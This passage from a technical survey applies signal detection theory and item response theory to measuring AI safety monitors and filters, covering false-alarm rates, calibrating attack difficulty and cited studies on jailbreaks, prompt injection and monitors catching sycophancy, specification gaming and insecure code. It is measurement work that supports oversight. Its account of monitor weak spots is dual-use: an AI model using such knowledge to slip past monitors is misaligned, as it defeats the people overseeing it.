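Q is worse than P at telling attacks from harmless cases, even though it looks better. If P also accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, it would catch 95% of these attacks, and if Q were limited to 1%, it would catch 20%. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't show this, because Q's lead of 0.49 is the same at every difficulty.

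Harmless cases do expose it. Let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $H$ the detection rate on attacks of difficulty 0. Then

$$c = -z(F), \qquad d = z(H) - z(F).$$

Wixted compares two participants. One recognises 84% of old faces and mistakes 16% of new faces for old ones. The other's figures are 98% and 50%. Their average accuracies are 84% and 74%, but both have a separation of about 2.

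Wixted follows the usual convention of measuring the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. That convention would be awkward for monitors because harder attacks move the midpoint, so an unchanged monitor would seem to have become more cautious. *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory*, a meta-analysis of memory experiments, instead uses a threshold computed from the false-alarm rate alone, as $c$ is here.

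### Two tests with paired cases

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' work. The monitor reads a task and a response, then gives a true-or-false answer on whether the response contains misbehaviour. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one harmless response to the same task. Misbehaviour takes the place of the attack and is of three kinds: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, such as giving up a right answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one; and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how the task is set or graded).

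Across the 22 monitors, the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, much as language models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more benign ones. The moderate correlation suggests that the monitors differ in both threshold and separation. If only threshold varied, they would all lie on one falling curve, and if only separation varied, fewer misses would not come with more false alarms.

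Yang and colleagues also compared instructions that required only a verdict with instructions that also required the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported. The table shows how four monitors' results changed when the evidence requirement was added. Its last two columns apply the formulas above, treating all the misbehaviour as having difficulty 0.

| Monitor | Misbehaviour caught | False-alarm rate | Attack-only ability | Separation |
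|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% → 75% | 32% → 50% | 0.36 → 0.67 | 0.83 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% → 87% | 41% → 53% | 0.95 → 1.13 | 1.18 → 1.05 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% → 93% | 36% → 58% | 1.04 → 1.48 | 1.39 → 1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% → 80% | 39% → 36% | 0.52 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 1.20 |

All four monitors caught more misbehaviour, but only Qwen3-14B became better at distinguishing it from acceptable responses. The other three flagged more of both and became slightly worse at telling them apart, though the drop is small enough that chance may explain it. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording the instructions mainly trades misses against false alarms, which fits those three monitors.

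Training can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on sycophancy questions and then tested it on specification gaming in code. The model's miss rate fell from 43.3% to 15.2%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 46.6% to 79.0%. Attack-only ability rose from 0.17 to 1.03, while separation barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.22.

Fine-tuning the same model on insecure code had the opposite effect on the same test, raising the miss rate to 89.9% and lowering the false-alarm rate to 1.0%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, which is right for anyone using the monitor unchanged. By the formulas, attack-only ability fell to −1.28 but separation rose to 1.05, so a lower threshold might recover much of the loss. The separation estimate is rough because it rests on at most four false alarms.

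The second study concerns filters that developers place around a chatbot. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) merged five public datasets, removed overlapping prompts and kept 417 harmful ones in ten categories. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. The table below shows the rates for six filters on these prompts without any jailbreak. The last two columns again come from the formulas.

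| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Attack-only ability | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 3.04 | 0 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 1.88 | 3.06 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.74 | 2.38 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | −0.08 | 1.48 |

A rate of exactly 100% would make $z$ infinite, so PromptGuard's row uses a standard correction, described by Wixted, that counts half a case as an error. PromptGuard ranks first on attack-only ability and last on separation. LlamaGuard also overtakes GradSafe, but with 417 prompts of each kind, both that difference and o3's lead over LlamaGuard could easily be due to chance.

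Xin and colleagues conclude that filters stop most jailbreaks, and they name PromptGuard and o3 as examples. PromptGuard's high detection rates are poor evidence for this because it also flagged every harmless prompt. The o3 results could still support the conclusion, since o3 caught at least 90% of most kinds of jailbreak at the input. However, the table gives false-alarm rates only for plain prompts. These may be a poor guide to false alarms on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, most of which Lakera Guard flagged in BELLS-O.

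### Fixing the false-alarm rate first

The most direct remedy is to set the monitors' thresholds so that they all flag the same share of one set of harmless cases before running the attacks and calibrating. All monitors then have the same $c$, so differences in ability are differences in separation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, P's ability is 0.17 and Q's is −0.83, which ranks them correctly.

This remedy needs a threshold that testers can adjust. The monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench returned only true or false. Testers can reword the instructions to such a monitor, but this gives them little control over its false-alarm rate.

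The chosen false-alarm rate can also decide which monitor ranks higher if the bell curves differ in width. Suppose monitor R's scores on some attack have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while monitor S's have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2. Both score harmless cases as before. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, S catches 53% and R 37%. At 20%, R catches 88% and S 80%. Wixted reports that the widths often differ in real data, and considers the area under the ROC curve more robust for applied work. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case. But that area is 0.92 for R and 0.87 for S, so R ranks higher by area even though it does worse at 1%. A developer who can tolerate very few false alarms should compare monitors at the rate they intend to use.

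Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many harmless cases. If a monitor flags none of $N$ harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/N$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 harmless cases, compared with about 10,000 for a rate of 1%.

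Smaller tests leave the threshold very uncertain. With 417 harmless prompts, as in the study by Xin and colleagues, four false alarms would give a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.4%. $c$ could then be anywhere from 1.97 to 2.79, and $d$ would be uncertain by the same amount. The half-case correction can hide this uncertainty. It gives a monitor with no false alarms in 50 cases $c = 2.33$, and one with none in 500 cases $c = 3.09$, so a longer test alone can raise a monitor's $d$ by 0.76.

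Ordinary traffic can supply this many harmless cases, but someone has to check that they are harmless. If one case in a thousand is actually an attack and the monitor correctly flags it, those correct flags alone produce an apparent false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### Harmless cases as test questions

A false-alarm rate is a weighted average over the harmless cases in a test, just as a detection rate is over the attacks, so it depends on which cases the test includes. With the plain instructions, DeepSeek-V3 flagged 21% of the harmless responses in the sycophancy part of AutoMonitor-Bench and 65% of those in the specification-gaming part. Harmless prompts on dangerous topics probably also produce more false alarms than everyday traffic would, so rates from different studies can't be compared without some adjustment.

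Item response theory can make that adjustment by treating each harmless case as a question whose right answer is "not flagged". If the monitor's scores on a harmless case have mean $h$ instead of 0, the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(c-h)$, so cases with a higher $h$ are harder.

Adding harmless cases to a Rasch model with one ability per monitor would not work. Raising the threshold makes a monitor worse on attacks and better on harmless cases, so its estimated ability would depend on the share of attacks in the test. On equal numbers of harmless cases with $h=0$ and attacks of difficulty 0, P is right 78% of the time and Q 77%. If attacks make up more than about 52% of the test, Q is right more often than P.

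A tendency to favor one answer also distorts estimates of question difficulty. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Those who are reluctant to say "same" do better on pairs of different people, so those pairs look easier. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) warns that this makes it invalid to compare difficulties between groups with different tendencies, such as students and forensic examiners. By the same reasoning, a panel of monitors that are reluctant to flag attacks would make attacks look hard and harmless cases look easy.

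The model needs two numbers for each monitor. Güsten, Berron and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data*, built such a model for people who judge whether they have seen a picture before. Every old or new picture has its own difficulty. A person knows the answer with a probability $r$ that follows the Rasch model, and otherwise guesses "old" with a personal probability $\gamma$:

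$$P(\text{right}) = \begin{cases} r + (1-r)\,\gamma & \text{old picture} \\ r + (1-r)(1-\gamma) & \text{new picture.} \end{cases}$$

If the model were applied to a monitor, attacks would replace the old pictures, harmless cases would replace the new ones, and $\gamma$ would be the monitor's tendency to flag when in doubt. In simulations with tests too hard for the average person, the model's ability estimates correlated at 0.852 with the true abilities, against 0.794 for the plain Rasch model. The model had an advantage there because the simulated data came from it. It also predicted held-out answers better than the Rasch model in real data from 1,554 adults, which is more persuasive evidence. Nobody in this literature has yet tried the model on monitors, and a threshold on a continuous score may describe their errors better than guessing does.

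This remedy requires a large panel of monitors. If 20 monitors each flag a harmless case independently with 1% probability, about 82% of such cases will get no flags, and the data can't show how easy those cases are. The method works best on borderline harmless cases, which monitors flag often enough for their difficulties to be estimated.

### Reporting separation and threshold

Testers can also leave the threshold where the developer set it and report $d$ and $c$ as two scores. This suits monitors that give only verdicts, and it lets a buyer see whether a weak result comes from poor separation or from where the threshold is set. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, did something similar for 44 open language models. The models were not monitors; they had to decide whether a situation called for an action, such as using a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini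 had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold by itself. They shifted the models' internal activations in a chosen direction, then trained four models to imitate their own shifted versions. The four models acted more readily, with no significant change in how well they recognised when action was right. Training on the correct answers improved recognition but also moved the threshold. This supports treating recognition and the threshold as separate properties, at least in language models, and many monitors are language models.

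Ranking monitors on two scores requires someone to decide how many extra false alarms a better detection rate is worth. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, which cannot be tested with only one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. The threshold also may not carry over from one test to another. The thresholds that Dong and colleagues measured on their own test did not consistently predict the same models' thresholds on other benchmarks. If monitors behave similarly, buyers will have to measure the false-alarm rate again on their own traffic.

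Where monitors provide scores, fixing the false-alarm rate first seems best, because it keeps a single ability per monitor and sets the threshold without relying on the shape of the curves. It also protects the calibration of the attacks. Without a fixed rate, if the zero of the scale is the panel's average ability, raising every panel member's threshold by one unit makes every attack look one unit harder, even though the attacks are the same and the monitors separate them from harmless behavior just as well.

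## How is the difficulty of an attack calibrated?

Testers calibrate attacks by running them against a panel of monitors, because they can't tell how difficult an attack is from its text. They then estimate each attack's difficulty and its discrimination (how well it separates strong monitors from weak ones) from the pattern of catches and misses. Nearly all published work on calibration uses language models or coding agents as the test takers, so applying it to monitors is mostly an inference. The statistics are the same, but monitor panels are usually much smaller than the panels in that work.

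### Choosing the attacks and the panel

An attack is most informative about a monitor that has roughly an even chance of catching it, so a set needs attacks close to the ability of each monitor it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends first writing a specification that lists the kinds of attack, the number of each, the spread of difficulty wanted within each kind and the scoring rule. It compares two ways of spending 50 hours on finding attacks against a model. Fifty people working for an hour each will cover many kinds of attack, but may find none that separate strong systems. Five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind will find harder attacks, but these may not separate weak systems. The difficulties in a specification are guesses until the panel has run, so it makes sense to collect more attacks than the final set needs.

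The panel needs a spread of ability for the same reason. If its best monitor has ability 1, it catches an attack of difficulty 3 only 12% of the time, and the panel's results can barely distinguish a difficulty of 3 from one of 5. Near-copies of a monitor add hardly any information. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted an IRT model to 19,164 questions answered by 114 LLMs, which they chose so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlating at 0.8 or more. They still put the effective number of independent test takers below 114, because LLMs share training data and methods. Their study is a fairly close precedent for monitors, since the LLMs judged other systems' answers on four of its seven benchmarks.

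A panel member is a whole monitoring system, including its instructions and threshold. Rewording the instructions alone can change a monitor's false-alarm rate, as it did in AutoMonitor-Bench. Testers should therefore fix every setting before the first run and, where possible, set the monitors to the same false-alarm rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran their language models at zero temperature, the least random setting, with the same length limit for every answer.

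They also took one response per prompt, which is risky if a system's answers vary between runs. The alternative is to run each attack several times and fit the model to the number of catches. Bulut (2026) did this in *Model or Scaffold?* for coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where most of the 143 entries had tried each of 89 tasks five times. Reducing the five tries to a majority verdict barely changed the results. Repeated runs can't make up for a small panel, because they show how reliably one monitor catches an attack, not how other monitors would do.

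The records also need checking. Bulut found two coding agents whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported success rate of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Including both agents would have inflated one of the study's variance estimates more than fivefold.

### Mislabelled attacks

Some supposed attacks are harmless, as were several of the requests that Chouldechova and colleagues read. A good monitor lets such a case through, and the test counts that as a miss. Suppose all the monitors on a panel have an ability near $\bar\theta$ and flag a share $f$ of harmless cases. A harmless case labelled as an attack then gets an estimated difficulty of about

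$$\hat b \approx \bar\theta + \ln\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

Harmless text mislabeled as an attack gets a difficulty 2.9 logits above the panel's ability if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 4.6 logits above it if the rate is 1%. A real attack would look this hard only if monitors flagged it as rarely as they flag harmless text. The hardest "attacks" in a newly calibrated set are therefore the first ones to check for wrong labels.

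An attack that few monitors catch may be very hard, or its label may be wrong. Looking at which monitors caught it may help distinguish the two, because the few catches of a real attack should come mostly from the abler monitors. Land and Bikel used this idea to build a test for wrong answer keys. For each question, they fitted two curves for the probability that a model's answer matches the key, one rising to 1 for a very able model and the other falling to 0, and compared how well they explained the answers. If the falling curve fits better, abler models tend to disagree with the key, which makes the key suspect.

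The test flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% of the unambiguous questions had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after reading other models' arguments on both sides. It was also on the panel, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged. Biases that all the models share could still affect both the test and GPT-5.4's judgments.

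For monitors, the method would depend on the thresholds. Unless testers set all monitors to the same false-alarm rate, a monitor with a low threshold gets a high ability estimate from attacks alone and also flags more harmless cases. A harmless case mislabelled as an attack will then seem to be caught mainly by "able" monitors, as a hard attack would be. At a common false-alarm rate, the curve for a typical harmless case is roughly flat. It may fall for a harmless case that looks suspicious, if better monitors flag it less often.

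A curve can fall even when the label is right. Land and Bikel's method flagged six questions from a graduate-level science test with carefully checked answers. Weak models seemed to guess on these questions, while strong models agreed on a plausible wrong answer. Something similar could happen with attacks, for example if a crude filter catches an odd string of text that a more able monitor dismisses as harmless. Deleting every such attack would remove evidence of real weaknesses in good monitors, so a person should read each one first.

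### Fitting the model with a small panel

The next step is to estimate difficulty from the grid of catches and misses. The best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity for an attack that every monitor catches and plus infinity for one that every monitor misses. Similarly, a monitor that catches every attack has no finite ability estimate. Attacks that every monitor catches or every monitor misses are common in small panels. If 20 monitors of ability 0 face an attack of difficulty 3, each has a 4.7% chance of catching it, and there is a 38% chance that they all miss it.

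Analysts usually drop items on which the whole panel gives the same answer. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model agreed, mostly because all the models were right. This does no harm when the aim is to compare the panel's members. But an attack that the whole panel missed may separate a new and better monitor from the rest, so testers should set it aside, check its label and keep it for later panels.

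The estimate of discrimination, $a$, can also grow without limit. This happens when every monitor above some ability catches an attack and every monitor below it misses, because a steeper curve then always fits better. With five monitors of known abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an attack with difficulty 0 and an ordinary discrimination of 1, the chance of such a split is 57%. With nine monitors spread evenly over the same range, it is still 20%.

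*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a two-parameter model never converged when fitted with 15 language models as test takers. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2. A penalty on extreme discriminations had limited the discriminations, but the other parameters grew instead. A one-parameter model converged on the same data. The paper cites a traditional recommendation of at least 200 test takers for the two-parameter model.

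Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem by simulation. They took question parameters and spreads of ability from six language-model benchmarks, generated answers under three common IRT models, and compared the recovered values with the true ones across 18,000 conditions. They tested four estimation tools:

- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the most probable question parameters.
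- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which show how uncertain each one is.
- Variational inference approximates that range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is faster.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network learns abilities and question parameters together. It comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, who used it on 41,871 questions.

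The classical estimators could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle large benchmarks, but their question parameters and rankings could be unreliable when there were few test takers or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers were too few to recover question parameters well.

Studies of monitors have tested about 30 monitors or fewer. BELLS-O tested 33, AutoMonitor-Bench 22 and Young ten. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of an attack's difficulty is at best $2/\sqrt{N}$ for a panel of $N$ monitors, which is 0.37 logits for 30 monitors and 0.14 for 200. Adding attacks doesn't make the estimate for any one attack much more precise, because it still depends on one verdict per monitor. The monitors' abilities also may not follow a bell curve, because small classifiers and large general-purpose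 models could form two clusters.

### Regularisation

The usual remedy is regularisation, which pulls back extreme estimates by adding a prior assumption about which values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on both discrimination and difficulty (strictly, on a combination of the two) and tested this on two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They randomly split their language models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They then took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

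| | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

These are averages over ten random splits. Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the "best" prompts was due to chance, because the highest of several hundred noisy estimates are mostly ones that noise has inflated. The test takers were models resisting harmful requests, but attacks chosen for how well they discriminate between monitors should have the same problem, and it would probably be worse with a smaller panel.

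Retention measures stability, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. A prior strong enough to make every discrimination equal would give 100% retention and remove all the information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests an overly strong prior is not the main reason for the improvement.

A prior also gives a finite difficulty to an attack that no monitor caught, but the number depends heavily on the prior because the misses show only that the attack is hard. Suppose 20 monitors of ability 0 all miss an attack. If the prior for its difficulty is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.1. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 3.2.

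The other way to stabilise a fit is to estimate fewer parameters. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that adding discrimination did not improve predictions over the Rasch model even with 172 language models, probably because that was still too few test takers. Using the simpler model may change ability estimates very little. Bulut found that discrimination improved the fit for coding agents, but that abilities from the two models correlated at 0.995. For a panel of 20 or 30 monitors, the Rasch model seems the safer default, with discrimination added only under a fairly strong prior.

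### Checking the fit

Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted model to test how well it recovers known parameters. Cong and colleagues did this for their language-model graders. They treated the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth and calculated the chance of a right verdict in every cell of the grid. They then used those chances to draw a new grid of right and wrong verdicts, fitted the model to it, and compared the new estimates with the originals on the same scale. For monitors, this comparison would show how far a difficulty estimate typically shifts by chance alone. If it shifts by a logit, testers shouldn't rely on differences of half a logit between attacks.

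Recovery can be excellent even when the model is wrong, because the model itself generated the data. Predicting results that were left out of the fit is a better test. Land and Bikel hid a random tenth of the answers, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They used a score that penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. The fitted model scored 0.271, compared with 0.339 for predicting each answer from the share of models that got the question right. The fit was worst on the parts of the data with the most suspected wrong answer keys, so a poor fit in one part of the data may also point to bad labels.

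### Difficulty depends on the panel

Land and Bikel fixed their scale by setting the panel's average ability to about 0 and its standard deviation to about 1. If the panel's abilities were twice as spread out, two attacks that had been 1 unit apart would be only half a unit apart. Such changes to the scale's zero and unit are harmless as long as testers convert one scale to the other, which they can do using anchor attacks that appear in both sets.

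A different kind of panel can also change the order of the attacks, and no conversion can repair that. Here is a made-up example in which two panels of ten monitors face the same two attacks:

| | Caught by specialised classifiers | Caught by general language models |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak pattern | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Harmful question asked outright | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The direct question is the harder attack for the classifiers and the easier one for the language models. Some specialised monitors in the first BELLS study showed this pattern. Truong and colleagues similarly interpret a question's difficulty in terms of the share of a "population of interest" that would fail it. Researchers who publish attack difficulties should therefore name the monitors used to measure them, and those who reuse the difficulties should check whether the monitor under test resembles those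 monitors.

### Predicting the difficulty of new attacks

Running a whole panel on every new attack is expensive. An alternative is to predict difficulty from an attack's features. In explanatory IRT, the difficulty of attack $j$ is

$$b_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{j1} + \beta_2 x_{j2} + \dots + \varepsilon_j,$$

where the $x$ values describe the attack, for example its kind, language or length. The weights $\beta$ come from attacks that a panel has already faced, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. Amortised calibration works in a similar way but takes its features from a language model's numerical representation of the text. A new question then costs one prediction instead of a full round of testing.

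Truong and colleagues tried amortised calibration on 22 datasets with 217,268 questions, including some on safety, and report that it did about as well as ordinary calibration. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of coding tasks from agents' results, then trained a linear model to predict it from information including each task's text, reference solution and tests. On all four benchmarks, this beat predicting each agent's average success rate for every new task, a weak baseline because it ignores difficulty. Crude features can explain very little. In Bulut's data, the software project a task came from accounted for only 7% of the variance in difficulty.

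Prediction errors matter less when they average out across attacks. Suppose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the features explain half the variance. A single prediction is typically off by about 1.1 logits, but the average over 100 attacks with independent errors is off by only 0.11, which is good enough for scoring a monitor. If the attacks are of a new kind, the predictor may underestimate the difficulty of all of them, and using more attacks won't reduce that error. This case is more worrying because new kinds of attack are the ones testers would most like to rate before a panel has seen them.

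Testers can also simulate the panel. Ormerod (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, trained a language model to imitate students of different abilities, including their typical mistakes, and derived response curves for exam questions from its answers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used neural networks instead of people as test takers. Monitors are already machines, so testers could enlarge a small panel by training extra classifiers of varying quality, though classifiers trained on similar data might miss the same attacks.

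### Checking generated attacks against human-written ones

Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the request. Because the reward used predictions instead of measured results, the model could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. A sample of its questions therefore has to be tested on a real panel.

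It helps to give the same panel of monitors human-written items as well as AI-written ones. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) describes a similar comparison in which some students took AI-written exams and others took exams made of standardised-test questions. A preliminary test linked the two groups, so the researchers could estimate all the questions on one scale. The design is simpler with monitors because every monitor can take both sets. Testers can then compare the spread of difficulty and discrimination in the two sets, and check whether the monitors come out in the same order on both.

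There is reason to expect generated attacks to differ in difficulty from human-written ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to generate attacks. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection challenge, its attacks succeeded against the target models substantially more often than the human-written attacks they replaced. Generated attacks can also be too easy for particular monitors, as the Mistral-written cases in BELLS-O were for a Mistral monitor.

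### What the attacker's capability predicts

An attacker's general capability is a rough guide to the strength of a new attack, if the kind of attacker is known. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, in which an attacker tried to make a target produce a harmful behaviour. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For each pair, they used the success rate of the best of four attack methods, with up to 25 tries per goal.

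Averaged over the targets, success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's score. For a given target, it followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap $\delta$, the attacker's score minus the target's after converting both to logits:

$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k_0 + k_1\delta.$$

The median curve had $k_0 = -0.79$ and $k_1 = 1.73$. On this curve, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of goals, one that is a logit more capable on 72%, and one that is a logit less capable on 7%. This has the form of a Rasch model in which an attack's strength depends only on which attacker made it. A curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched the success rates against closed reasoning models that were more capable than any of the attackers.

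Most of the exceptions were defending models. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues warned that a weak model trained specifically to attack might not fit the trend either. Such training can make a large difference, as GPT-Red, which received it, has since outperformed frontier models without it as an attacker.

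Later studies of target models only partly support the trend. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that more capable models were better attackers, and linked their strength to skill at other cybersecurity tasks. Panfilov and colleagues had found the closest link with social science knowledge, so the relevant skill may depend on the kind of attack. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a frontier attacker raised the average success rate from about 28% to 40%, but the extra capability made no difference on two topics where the target refused firmly. Larger attackers within one model family were not reliably better. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested faithfulness rather than harmfulness, a small model was the most successful attacker, beating one with 72 billion parameters.

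Only the attacker's half of this relationship has much chance of applying to monitors. A small classifier trained only to detect attacks has no meaningful score on a knowledge test, so there is no gap between attacker and monitor to calculate. More capable attackers plausibly also write attacks that are harder to detect, but these studies did not measure detection, and an attack that is more persuasive to a model might be easier for a monitor to spot.

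A predicted difficulty is therefore best used as a prior that panel results can correct. Suppose the difficulty predicted from the attacker's record is 2, give or take 1, and the estimate from a panel's verdicts is 1, with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined estimate of 1.2. Before any monitor has seen the attack, the prediction of 2 is the only estimate, and any score based on it should reflect its wide margin of error.

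### Splitting difficulty into attacker, method and goal

A measure of an attacker's general capability does not account for its method or intended harm. Research on coding agents offers a way to estimate the contributions of such factors separately. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts and controls when it can retry. Ge and colleagues expressed an agent's ability as the sum of a model term and a scaffold term, which let them predict results for untested combinations. Bulut added a third term for each model-scaffold pair, since a scaffold may suit one model better than another.

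The same idea can apply to the other side of the Rasch formula, though this is an extrapolation from coding agents to attacks:

$$b = b_0 + u_{\text{attacker}} + v_{\text{method}} + w_{\text{goal}} + r.$$

Here $r$ covers the effects of particular combinations of attacker, method and goal, along with anything specific to the individual attack. Suppose five attackers each use four methods for ten goals, which makes 200 attacks, and 20 monitors face them all. Each attack's own difficulty is estimated from 20 verdicts, but each attacker's contribution is estimated from 800. Splitting difficulty into these parts therefore also partly compensates for a small panel of monitors.

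Splitting an attack's difficulty into contributions from the attacker and the method works only if attackers and methods occur in different combinations. If each attacker always uses its own method, the data can't separate the two contributions, because adding 1 to the attacker's and subtracting 1 from the method's leaves the total unchanged. Bulut had this problem with 166 results from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model seemed to account for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. Among the 35 results where models and scaffolds did occur in different combinations, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, though the interval for the scaffold's share still ran from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds are mixed far more, gave 88%, 8% and 4%. These figures don't support Stanford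 AIMS Lab's claim that agents' performance depends on the scaffold as much as on the model.

On both benchmarks, Bulut's tests rejected a statistical model without the pair term, but the term was small enough for predictions to work fairly well. When the model and the scaffold had each appeared elsewhere but never together, the predicted success rate on SWE-bench Verified was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, no better than the 7.2 from simply averaging the same model's other results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the prediction error was 4.1 points, slightly better than the simple average's 4.9. In simulations where the pair mattered as much as the model, the error rose to 14 or 15 points.

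Nobody knows yet how large the combination effects are for attacks on monitors. The results of Panfilov and colleagues suggest that they may not be small for target models. Two of their four methods did worse than the others overall but better against the more robust targets. If methods differ in this way between monitors too, the term $v_{\text{method}}$ cannot capture the difference, because a method's difficulty would depend on the monitor.

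## How are scores from different attack sets put on one scale?

Suppose one laboratory calibrates attack set X on a panel of older monitors, and another calibrates set Y on a panel of newer ones. A score of 0.6 on set Y is not yet comparable with a score on set X, because each laboratory had to choose its own zero and unit. Calibration software usually sets the panel's average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If the newer monitors are better on average, zero on scale Y stands for a higher ability than zero on scale X.

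A straight line converts one scale to the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit:

$$\theta_X = A\,\theta_Y + B, \qquad b_X = A\,b_Y + B, \qquad a_X = a_Y/A .$$

Cook and Eignor, in *IRT Equating Methods*, show that this conversion leaves $a(\theta-b)$, and so every prediction, unchanged. $A$ and $B$ therefore can't be found from results on set Y alone. If both laboratories used the usual settings, $B$ is the mean ability of the Y panel on scale X, and $A$ is the standard deviation of the panel's ability on that scale. Under the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, which fixes the unit, so only $B$ is unknown. Finding the unknown values requires monitors that faced both sets or attacks that appear in both.

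### What has to be the same

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements for equating two tests. The tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Which test people take should make no difference to them. The conversion should not depend on which group of test takers was used to find it, and converting a score from test X to test Y and back should return the original score. The last requirement rules out ordinary regression, because the line that best predicts Y from X is not the reverse of the line that best predicts X from Y. Moses treats the requirements as goals that real tests never fully meet.

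For monitors, "the same conditions" should include the threshold, the rule for what counts as a flag, and the number of tries the attacker gets.

If two attack sets measure the same thing, the conversion between their scores should not depend on the group of monitors used to calculate it. The two jailbreak collections in BELLS-O, which rank GPT-5.4 and PIGuard in opposite orders, fail this test. Assuming the attacks within each collection are equally hard, the public collection is 0.6 logits harder than the benchmark's own when estimated from GPT-5.4's results and 2.3 logits easier when estimated from PIGuard's, so no single conversion fits both monitors.

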